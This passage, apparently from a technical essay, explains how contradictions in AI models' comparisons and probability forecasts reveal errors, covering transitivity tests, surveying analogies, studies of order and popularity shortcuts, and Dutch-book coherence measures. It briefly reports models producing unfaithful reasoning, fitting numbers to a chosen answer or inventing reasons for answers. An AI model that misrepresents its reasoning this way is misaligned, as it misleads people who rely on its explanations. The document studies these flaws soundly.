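In the fitted column, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C, since 2/3 + 5/3 = 7/3. When every pair is compared, an item's fitted score is its average lead over all the items, counting a lead of zero over itself. A's score is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, B's is 1/3 and C's is −4/3. The circulating part is the same size for every pair and runs from A to B to C and back to A.

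The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add. The claims' total squared size is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, of which 26/3 fits and 16/3, or 38%, circulates. Separating them is an ordinary least-squares calculation, which a computer can do quickly for thousands of items, unlike the fewest-reversals problem for yes-or-no answers. Comparisons by ratio ("A is twice as long as B") work the same way after taking logarithms. So do repeated yes-or-no answers, if the examiner converts the win rates into log odds, which add along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model.

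When some pairs haven't been compared, a longer loop can be inconsistent even though no triangle is. Suppose six rivers are arranged in a ring, and the system compares only neighbours and says that each river is one unit longer than the next. There are no triangles to check, but the differences around the loop sum to 6 instead of 0. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the circulating part again, into *curl*, which shows up in triangles, and a *harmonic* part, which shows up only in longer loops. They say, loosely, that if most of the inconsistency is curl, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable.

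A circulating part doesn't always produce a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives an example where A leads B by α, B leads C by α and A leads C by 2α, with a circulation of size β added round the loop. The graded version of strong transitivity fails once β exceeds α/2, but a cycle appears only when β exceeds 2α. Graded claims can therefore be used to detect errors that wouldn't show up in yes-or-no answers to the same questions.

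Noise also produces circulation, but an examiner can account for it by asking about each pair more than once. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that with many items the average squared residual per pair approaches ψ² + σ²/m. Here σ² is the variance of a single answer, m is the number of times the examiner asks about each pair, and ψ² is the circulation that remains however large m is. The examiner can estimate σ² from the spread of repeated answers and then test whether ψ² is greater than zero. The test only works if the comparisons contain loops. If a system compares only A with B, B with C and C with D, some set of scores always fits its comparisons perfectly.

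### Errors that close every loop

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small residual shows that the comparisons support a single ranking, but that ranking may still be false.

True differences in length always fit one set of scores, so they have no circulating part. The total squared error in a system's claims therefore equals the squared circulating part plus the squared error in the fitted part. Only the circulating part can be measured without ground truth. If the only mistake in the triangle was A−C, which should have been 5, the total squared error is 16. The circulating part accounts for 16/3 of this, and the other 32/3 is error in the fitted gaps, which are all too small.

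Isolated mistakes are much easier to see when there are more items. If a system compares all pairs among n items and gets one difference wrong, a fraction (n−2)/n of the squared error appears as inconsistency around cycles. This fraction is a third for three items and 93% for thirty. The same fraction applies on average when the errors are independent and have equal variance.

Errors attached to the items behave quite differently. Suppose the system overestimates each river by its own amount b, so that it claims A−B is too large by b_A − b_B. Round any loop these errors cancel:

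(b_A − b_B) + (b_B − b_C) + (b_C − b_A) = 0

None of the error circulates, whatever the values of b and however many rivers there are. A system that adds length to famous rivers has this kind of bias, and so does one that overstates every difference by 10%, because differences that sum to zero around a loop still do when each is multiplied by 1.1. Repeating the questions or checking more loops doesn't reveal either bias.

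Surveyors deal with the same problem in physical measurements. In levelling, they carry a height across country by sighting through a horizontal telescope at graduated staffs on successive points and adding up the height differences. If they return to the starting point, the total should be zero, and they call any discrepancy the *misclosure*. If a surveyor misreads one staff by 10 cm, the misclosure is 10 cm.

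If a levelling staff has the wrong scale, closing the loop does not reveal the error. Suppose its markings make every metre read as 1.0001 m. A party that climbs 200 m records 200.02 m on the way up and 200.02 m on the way down, so the loop closes perfectly even though the recorded summit is 2 cm too high. GPS World describes a small field test by the US National Geodetic Survey in which some rods gave an error of almost 7 mm over a 180 m section with a rise of 10 m. The forward and backward measurements were similar, but both differed from the standard.

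Geologists who need accurate heights therefore treat random and systematic errors separately. The US Geological Survey's *Leveling Error Analysis* uses misclosures, the disagreements between forward and backward runs, to estimate random error, which grows with the square root of the distance. A miscalibrated rod instead produces errors in proportion to the height climbed, so an apparent change in elevation that follows the shape of the hills is suspicious. A 1978 survey from Chatsworth to Woodland Hills in California failed this test, and the geologists used a 1974 survey of the route instead.

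The test requires a specific suspected source of error and outside knowledge of how that error behaves, and it may still be inconclusive. Repeated levelling seemed to show that a large area of southern California had risen, and critics attributed part of the rise to errors that grew with height. *An assessment of the accuracy of the geodetic measurements* called the charge unfounded and judged errors from rod miscalibration trivial. Later, Craymer, Vaníček and Castle (1995), in *Estimation of rod scale errors in geodetic leveling*, examined 37 pairs of rods used in 55 levellings in the region. They found eight statistically significant signs of scale error, but advised caution about accepting them because of the extent to which they disagreed with independent checks.

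An examiner can run a similar test on a system's claims about river lengths by checking, for example, whether the fitted scores rise with the rivers' fame. But longer rivers may well be more famous, so without some true lengths it is hard to tell whether such a pattern reflects bias or the rivers' actual lengths.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain the cycles in language models' answers. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks of 50 items each and asked them to choose between the items in all 1,225 pairs in each task. They repeated each question with four wordings of the instructions, both orders of presentation and random letters as labels. The factual tasks used US cities whose populations differed by at least 3,000 and isotopes with recorded half-lives.

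Their measure, the *strong-stochastic-transitivity deficit*, starts by ranking the items by average win rate. For every three items i, j and k in that order, it takes the shortfall

max(max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k), 0)

and averages over all such triples. In the earlier example with rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

For comparison, they built a null model in which the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve relating chance to gap must equal one half when the gap is zero and never fall as the gap grows, but it can otherwise take any shape. They fitted the curve to each model's answers, simulated 1,000 data sets from it and recalculated the deficit in each. The real deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. They repeated the test within each fixed wording and presentation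 order to check that pooling different prompts had not created the effect, and the real deficits were still larger.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings. The mixture assumes that a language model first picks one ordering at random, according to fixed weights, and then either tosses a coin or answers from that ordering's scores. Such mixtures can produce cycles even when each ordering is coherent. If a system uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Two orderings are enough to break the strong rule. If a system uses ABC 60% of the time and BCA 40%, B always beats C, but A beats B and C only 60% of the time each.

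The number of orderings is an effective count, which gives little weight to rare orderings. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a split of 90% and 10% counts as about 1.4. The table also shows the median excess deficit on the city task across the fixed wordings and orders.

| Model | Excess deficit, cities (percentage points) | Orderings, cities | Orderings, half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
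| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 1.11 | 2.97 |

Some of these counts are uncertain. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, which makes OLMo's 4.86 doubtful. The fit for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives did not converge properly. Still, in most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on cities and jokes.

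Some orderings on the moral dilemmas look like recognisable outlooks. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering that protected children and pregnant women and resembled the most common of three orderings in human answers. The second human ordering favoured lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives.

Chawla and colleagues interpret the orderings on factual tasks as "structured confusion" about particular items. Their main example is Denver. DeepSeek-R1's orderings disagreed widely about the city, and the two that placed it far too high had weights of 29% and 12%. Triples that included Denver broke the strong rule more than twice as often as the average triple. Qwen 2.5's orderings disagreed similarly about Louisville.

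If one of a model's orderings turned out to be the true one, an examiner could try to isolate it, which would be very useful. Chawla and colleagues don't report how well each ordering matches the truth, but they say that the scores followed the logarithm of population closely for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 and only weakly for Qwen 2.5. None of DeepSeek-R1's three orderings just described puts Denver in the right place. A model with only one ordering doesn't necessarily know the answers either. Chawla and colleagues suggest that on half-lives, models with partial knowledge split between several orderings, while those without it settle on a single uninformative one.

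### Other explanations of the cycles

A mixture of orderings can't fully explain the failures, because models with one ordering also failed the test. On half-lives, the excess deficit was 7.7 points for OLMo, 4.1 for Gemma 3 and 3.1 for Gemma 4, all with an effective count of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1, with about four orderings, had an excess of only 2.1 points. A single Bradley–Terry ordering always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so something else must have produced the excess in OLMo and the two Gemma models.

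Unequal uncertainty is a plausible explanation. The null model assumes the same noise for every item, and the river example above broke the strong rule with one ordering and one uncertain item. A model that is unsure about Denver might behave similarly. Unlike a mixture of three or more orderings, however, unequal noise in Thurstone's model can't make the underlying majorities form a cycle, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

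Errors may also be correlated, since whatever makes a model overrate Denver against Boston on one occasion may affect several comparisons at once. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from a mixture. The model might also compare different pairs on different grounds, perhaps fame for one pair of cities and the size of the surrounding state for another. Position bias is a less likely cause because the excess persisted when the order of presentation was fixed.

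The null model is an approximation because it uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores. This works well when the scores are close together compared with the noise, which is doubtful for a language model that is nearly certain about most pairs. An excess as small as Qwen 3.6's 0.02 points on cities may therefore be due more to this approximation than to the language model.

Indecision explains some cycles reported elsewhere. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, presenting each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B was almost entirely indecisive about close pairs, but its judgments of distant pairs were enough to recover a ranking comparable to those of much more consistent judges. A judge that can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C, is no more contradictory than the person tasting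 the cups of coffee. Chawla and colleagues allowed no ties, so indecision in their data would look like random choice, which the null model already allows for.

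## How language models compare facts

To find out whether contradictions mark errors, researchers have to test a system on facts they can look up. Lehmann and colleagues have the most detailed data of this kind. They took ten quantities from the public database Wikidata and asked language models both to compare items and to state each item's value.

| Quantity | Items | Pairs in which the more popular item has the larger value |
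|---|---|---|
| Atomic number of elements | 118 | 24% |
| Height of buildings | 1,000 | 50% |
| Population of cities | 1,000 | 63% |
| Population of countries | 196 | 68% |
| Elevation of mountains | 997 | 56% |
| Hotness of peppers | 45 | 61% |
| Social media followers of people | 999 | 58% |
| Length of rivers | 999 | 61% |
| Capacity of stadiums | 999 | 65% |
| Enrolment at universities | 1,000 | 61% |

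Lehmann and colleagues paired each item with one random partner from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half. They prompted each model 12 times per pair, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the items in both orders. The ten models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. To get each item's value, they asked the model in three wordings and kept its most confident answer.

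They then calculated three percentages over the same set of comparisons:

- *Pairwise accuracy* is how often the model's comparison was right.
- *Internal consistency* is how often the comparison agreed with the model's own numbers.
- *Numerical accuracy* is how often those numbers put the two items in the right order.

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy for every model. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than guessing, even though comparing the numbers they gave would have produced better answers. Larger models made more accurate comparisons, but Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models.

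### When a comparison conflicts with the model's own numbers

The three percentages are enough to work out how well a conflict marks an error. Let a be pairwise accuracy, n numerical accuracy and c internal consistency. A comparison has only two possible answers, so when the comparison and the numbers agree, they are both right or both wrong. When they conflict, exactly one is right. Therefore

share of comparisons where both are right = (a + n + c − 1)/2

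share where only the comparison is right = (1 + a − n − c)/2

Since n was larger than a for every model, the comparison was right in fewer than half of the conflicts. If, hypothetically, a is 70%, n is 80% and c is 70%, the comparison is wrong in 67% of the conflicts and in only 14% of the other cases. An examiner who didn't know any of the true values could still pick out a group of answers much more likely to be false.

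Some details of the design weaken this result a little. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues used the one closest to the truth, which favours the numbers over the comparisons. They also dropped unusable replies, which for Llama3-8B were 11% of cases on average and nearly half for one quantity. For cities, they asked for the population "including its metropolitan area" but didn't mention metropolitan areas in the comparisons. A model could truthfully give Boston the larger metropolitan population and another city the larger population within its limits, which would cause a false alarm, as in the drug trials.

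### Order, popularity and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three shortcuts the models might have used instead of their numbers: the order in which the prompt named the items, the items' popularity (measured by page views), and how closely an item's name was associated with words such as "longest" in ordinary text. Popular items are often larger, so a model that knows the facts can appear to follow popularity. To separate knowledge from shortcuts, they built a subset of the data in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other shortcuts and of whether the model's numbers were right.

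A *risk ratio* measures each effect. It is the model's accuracy when the shortcut points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the shortcut points to the wrong one. Order had the largest effect of the three in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, so that model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, with a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest.

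A simple statistical model that used only these shortcuts predicted the language models' choices 59% to 70% of the time, averaged over the ten quantities. For the smallest language models, it predicted choices better than their own numbers did. Lehmann and colleagues then sorted every answer by whether it agreed with the language model's own numbers and with the statistical model's prediction.

| Case | Agrees with the model's numbers | Agrees with the shortcuts | How often the comparison was right |
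|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Usually |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
| 3 | No | Yes | Usually wrong |
| 4 | No | No | Mixed, and the case was rare |

The smallest models had more answers in case 3 than in case 1, and the largest had more in case 1. Case 2 is ambiguous because either the numbers or the shortcuts could have produced the answer, so Lehmann and colleagues asked those questions again with the two items swapped. In almost every model, about 30% of the answers stayed the same even though the shortcut predictor now predicted the other item, which suggests that those answers came from the numbers. Many answers from the small and medium models changed with the order, although they had matched the model's numbers the first time.

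Larger models were also more selective about using their own numerical estimates. They tended to follow the estimates when the two values were far apart, and to fall back on shortcuts when the estimates were inaccurate or varied with the wording. This is sensible, but it means that a conflict between a strong model's estimates and its comparison suggests the estimates are unreliable too, so the examiner has less reason to trust them over the comparison.

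### Which biases leave contradictions

Someone who always called the more popular river longer would get 61% of these river pairs right. Someone who always gave the more popular element the higher atomic number would be right only 24% of the time, because popular elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen have low atomic numbers. Both sets of answers would be perfectly transitive because each follows a single ranking, even though most of the answers about elements would be false. The answers would also stay the same if the items were named in a different order.

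Sensitivity to order is much easier to detect. A system that always names the first river in the question gives contradictory answers when the examiner swaps the two. If swapping the order changes the answer for a share f of pairs, at least f/2 of all answers across both orders are false.

Counting cycles is a less reliable way to find this bias. If the examiner asks about each pair once and always names the rivers alphabetically, the system's answers form a perfect alphabetical ranking. If the examiner chooses the order at random, the answers are as incoherent as coin tosses.

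Asking the opposite question catches another kind of shortcut. A system that names the more famous river both when asked which is longer and when asked which is shorter contradicts itself. But a system that has learned to associate fame with length will still pass, because it will name the less famous river as the shorter one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ran a swap test on 15 of the strongest models of 2024 and early 2025. They used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. They filtered out ambiguous questions and had the models answer each remaining one ten times with step-by-step reasoning. They counted a pair as a systematic contradiction only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least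 50 percentage points and the difference matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question.

By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven pairs (0.14%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always denied that the Ajay River in India was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. It also usually denied the reverse, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

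Each contradiction of this kind proves that the model made an error on that pair, but the frequency of contradictions is a poor guide to a model's overall accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning contradicted itself about four times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.84% against 0.45%), although Arcuschin and colleagues found the two about equally accurate.

### Transitivity, order and negation together

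In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave ten models all three kinds of test. Their transitivity score is the share of randomly chosen sets of five items whose comparisons contain no cycle, which would be about 12% for random answers. The second score is the share of answers that stay the same when the two items swap places, and the third is the share that reverse when the question is reversed. The models judged which summary was more coherent, which document was more relevant to a query, and which event in a story came first or caused another. Event order is the closest of these tasks to a factual comparison. The table gives the percentage scores of five of the models on that task.

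| Model | Agreement with human labels | Transitivity | Order swap | Negation | Transitivity with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9 | 88.4 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 60.2 | 97.2 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.4 | 96.0 | 86.5 | 66.9 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 73.5 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 81.6 |

On event order, Phi-3-mini was the most transitive of the ten models but agreed least with the human labels. Across all ten, agreement with the labels had a correlation of about −0.1 with transitivity and 0.4 with the order-swap score. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

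Liu and colleagues found that transitivity correlated strongly with self-agreement, which is how often a model gives its own majority answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Self-agreement measures stability rather than accuracy. They also compared ten paraphrases of the same prompt and found that the order-swap score correlated strongly with the model's agreement with people.

Part of that second correlation follows from arithmetic. If the model's answer flips when the two items are swapped, exactly one of its two answers is right. If a share f of pairs flip, and the model is right on a share q of the others, its accuracy over both orders is f/2 + (1 − f)q. For any fixed q above one half, fewer flips mean higher accuracy. Transitivity has no such direct link to accuracy, because a model can eliminate cycles by following a false ranking consistently.

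### Step-by-step reasoning

All ten models that Liu and colleagues tested judged the order of events less transitively when they reasoned before answering, and their agreement with the human labels also fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have led the models to apply different standards to different comparisons.

Lehmann and colleagues found the opposite with three Qwen3 models. Step-by-step reasoning raised pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and agreement with the models' own numbers by almost as much. The effects of order, popularity and association became negligible for the two larger models, but order still strongly affected the smallest. One likely reason is that Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason step by step, whereas Liu and colleagues only prompted older models to do so. River lengths also suit this kind of reasoning, because a model can recall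 two numbers and compare them.

In the reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, a model sometimes seemed to settle on an answer and then produce numbers to match. At other times, its numbers differed from those it gave when asked for them directly. For example, when asked for elevations, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 m and Grand Colombier at 1,686 m. When asked which was lower, it used 1,482 m and 1,547 m in its reasoning and chose Mount Davis. This answer contradicted the first pair of elevations but was correct, since Mount Davis is 979 m high and Grand Colombier is 1,534 m.

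Arcuschin and colleagues found slightly more contradictions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they let it reason for longer. With longer reasoning, it also gave made-up reasons for answering "yes" or "no" to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

### Chains of entailment and category

Transitivity applies to logical relations between sentences as well as to quantities. If one sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, the first must contradict the third. In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) tested this and three similar rules on four language models trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They made the third sentence by replacing a word in the second with its antonym, so they could generate thousands of tests without anyone labelling them.

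The models broke this rule more often than the other rules, in 12% to 52% of cases depending on the model and the set of sentences. In one example, a premise about possible future regulation entailed "Regulation is a possibility for the future", which contradicted "Regulation is a possibility for the past". Yet the model classified the premise as entailing both sentences.

Here too, the models were less coherent on the collection where they were more accurate. On MNLI, a standard collection, they labelled 88% to 91% of the original pairs correctly but broke the rule in 26% to 35% of cases. On WANLI, a harder collection, their accuracy was 62% to 67%, but they broke the rule in 12% to 17% of cases.

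Wu and Last also describe labels that are all correct but break the rules. This can happen if "entails" means that a reader would probably infer the second sentence from the first, because a chain of probable inferences can end in an improbable one. A violation proves an error only if "entails" means that the second sentence must be true whenever the first is.

PROBCT, a set of tests by Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, looks at the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. One test links three statements: a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and a golden retriever is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues estimate how likely the model is to accept each statement's last word as a valid continuation. They then treat the three estimates as independent and calculate the probability that the rule holds:

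1 − p₁p₂(1 − p₃)

A model passes if its result is higher than 0.875, the result it would get if every estimate were one half. Larger models passed less often. In the Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 81% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest, and Llama 3 and Qwen3 showed similar declines.

A low pass rate here is weak evidence of incoherence. A model that estimates p₁, p₂ and p₃ at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.838 and fails. Those estimates are coherent, because if each premise has a 10% chance of being false, the conclusion can have a 20% chance of being false. Yet a model with no knowledge of dogs passes if it puts p₁ and p₂ at 0.1, whatever it gives for p₃.

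The same study also tested a simpler comparison, between a category and a broader one that contains it. Every dog is a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as probable as "dog". The smallest Gemma model gave the broader category the higher estimate in 65% of such cases, and the largest did so in only 30%. People usually call a golden retriever a dog, so a model that has learned how people write will give that word a higher probability, which doesn't imply that the animal isn't a mammal. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse.

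### Judges of quality

Many developers use language models to judge which of two texts is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined these judgments on answers from three models at a time. According to Pokharel and colleagues, it found that cycles were more common when the answers were close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested six judges on school texts and essays, and none produced any strict cycles. But up to 29% of triads broke transitivity because the judge was undecided about two close pairs but not about the third.

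That study also compared the judges' rankings with people's. On pairs that people rated far apart, a judge's consistency under an order swap strongly predicted how well its ranking matched people's (a correlation of 0.90), but the overall rate of transitivity violations was not a statistically significant predictor. There were only 12 data points, one for each judge on each set of texts.

Even a real cycle in these verdicts might not contain an error, since quality may not lie on a single scale. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate what a person would pay for various items and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

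### Do cycles point to the wrong answers?

No published study seems to have checked which individual answers in a language model's circular triads about facts were false. Pokharel and colleagues note that earlier work on cycles in models' judgments reported consistency and accuracy in separate tables. Lehmann and colleagues' data can't fill this gap because they compared each item with only a few others, so very few sets of three items had all three comparisons. The studies described here used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

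If the items have a true order, a cycle of three answers (A above B, B above C, C above A) always contains one or two false ones. An answer picked at random from a cycle is therefore false at least a third of the time. If a model makes independent errors on 10% of its comparisons, about 37% of the answers in cycles are false, nearly four times the overall rate. Real errors are not independent. For example, a model that overrates one city may produce many cycles involving it.

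Measuring this would take little new work because Chawla and colleagues' comparisons of American cities already cover every pair, and census figures give the correct answers.

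## What incoherent probabilities prove

Judgments of likelihood can contradict one another without forming a cycle. "More likely than" is transitive, like "longer than", but judgments of likelihood must also be consistent when events overlap or combine. If a prize is more likely to be behind door 1 than door 2, it must also be more likely to be behind door 1 or 3 than behind door 2 or 3. A forecaster who accepts the first claim and denies the second is incoherent, even though these judgments contain no circular triad.

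### Comparisons without numbers

In 1949 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tried to list all the rules that such comparisons must obey. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, gives them as five axioms:

- A certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one.
- "At least as likely as" is transitive.
- Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other.
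- If neither X nor Y can happen together with Z, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

Every probability distribution obeys these axioms. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, so that any ordering of finitely many events that obeys them fits some distribution. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an example that has only five outcomes. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present a version of it. Suppose that exactly one of five horses, a to e, will win a race, and that a forecaster makes four judgments about the winner:

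| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| a or b | c |
| a or c | b or d |
| b or c | a or e |
| d or e | a, b or c |

Horses a, b and c each appear twice in both columns, and d and e each appear once. If the judgments fitted a distribution, the probabilities in each column would therefore have the same total, 2P(a) + 2P(b) + 2P(c) + P(d) + P(e). But every event on the left is judged more likely than the one beside it on the right, so the left column would also need a higher total.

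The four judgments in the table compare eight different events, so they can't form a cycle. Any three of them fit some probability distribution. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that a forecaster can extend all four to an ordering of all 32 possible events without breaking any of the five axioms. An examiner could then ask about all 496 pairs of events and find no circular triads.

The contradiction shows up in bets. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, imagines offering somebody a series of choices between two tickets, each of which pays $1 if its event happens. The forecaster above would take the four tickets on the left, expecting them to do better than the four on the right, but both sets pay $2 if a, b or c wins and $1 if d or e wins. *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2022) proves a general result of this kind.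 A forecaster's preferred choices are systematically open to dominance, meaning that some alternative does better whatever happens, if and only if no probability distribution fits the comparisons behind them.

Dana Scott found a simple form of the missing condition in 1964. It applies to any list of paired events, with repeats allowed, in which the forecaster judges the first event in each pair to be no more likely than the second. If every possible outcome belongs to as many of the first events as of the second events, the forecaster must judge the two events in each pair equally likely. Some distribution fits the forecaster's comparisons if and only if they satisfy this condition and the first, second and fourth axioms.

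Transitivity is a special case. In a cycle, each event appears once as the first event and once as the second, so every outcome has equal counts. The rule about doors is another special case. In the race, the counts balance even though no event appears twice.

Scott's condition covers lists of every length. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite set of axioms about comparisons alone can replace it. If the language also allows sums of probabilities, a short list of axioms is enough. An examiner can write each comparison as an inequality between sums, as in the race, and have a computer look for probabilities that satisfy them all.

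A violation proves an error only if the forecaster was judging probability. Snow points out that calling one event "more credible" than another could instead mean that its most plausible outcome is more plausible than the other's. On that reading, "a or b" and "a or c" tie whenever a is the most plausible of the three, even if c is more plausible than b. This breaks de Finetti's last axiom, but Snow argues that ordering events this way is reasonable. It is also doubtful that forecasters should have to satisfy the fourth axiom. Konek notes that people often have no opinion about which of two events is more likely, and a system that declines to compare them hasn't contradicted itself.

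### Dutch books

A numerical forecast is harder to call false than a factual claim. If a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7, neither outcome refutes the forecast. But suppose the forecaster also gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. The two forecasts are incoherent because they add up to 1.2, while the right probabilities must add up to 1. Their errors therefore total at least 0.2, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 0.1 or more.

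*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of coherence condition. Some conditions determine a probability exactly from others. For example, the probabilities of a warm rainy day and a cold rainy day must add up to the probability of a rainy day. Other conditions only set limits, because no probability can be below 0 or above 1. If the probability of warmth is 0.8 and the probability of rain is 0.7, the probability of a warm rainy day must be at least 0.5.

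De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a *Dutch book* against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens. The theorem assumes that the forecaster will buy or sell, at a price equal to an event's stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5 pays a bettor 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. Exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to get back $1. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets from the forecaster instead of selling them.

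Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the largest guaranteed profit to measure how incoherent an AI model's forecasts are. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The largest guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

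The expression in brackets is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor who could win 20 cents for certain could win any amount by betting more. This problem is another linear program, and solving it doesn't require knowing which events happen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call its optimal value the *arbitrage profit*.

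They also prove that the arbitrage profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest gap for any single event. The proof has three steps:

1. The worst outcome for the bettor is as bad as the worst probability distribution over outcomes, because an average can't be lower than its lowest part. The minimum can therefore run over distributions instead.
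2. By the minimax theorem, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, so the distribution can come first and the bets second.
3. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the one in the distribution. The profit is the size of that gap.

This also proves de Finetti's theorem, since the profit is zero exactly when some distribution matches every stated probability. It shows that at least one stated probability differs from the correct one by at least the arbitrage profit. For 0.7 and 0.5, the profit is 0.1, as before.

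Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a ticket |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a ticket |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a ticket |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. The bettor receives 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111, more from the sale than the two purchases cost. The tickets then cancel out, because the ticket on the wide range pays exactly when one of the tickets on the narrow ranges does. The nearest coherent forecast raises each of the first two probabilities by about 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount.

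Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 events of this kind on each of 100 occasions, with each question in a separate session. The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So on an average occasion, at least one of the Mistral model's 14 probabilities was wrong by about 20 percentage points, whatever the correct probabilities were. The measure also works for events that haven't happened yet. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its next-day figure.

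Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. About 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only a little. Adding irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised the profit by as much as an order of magnitude. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, so here too an examiner should ask each question in a fresh session.

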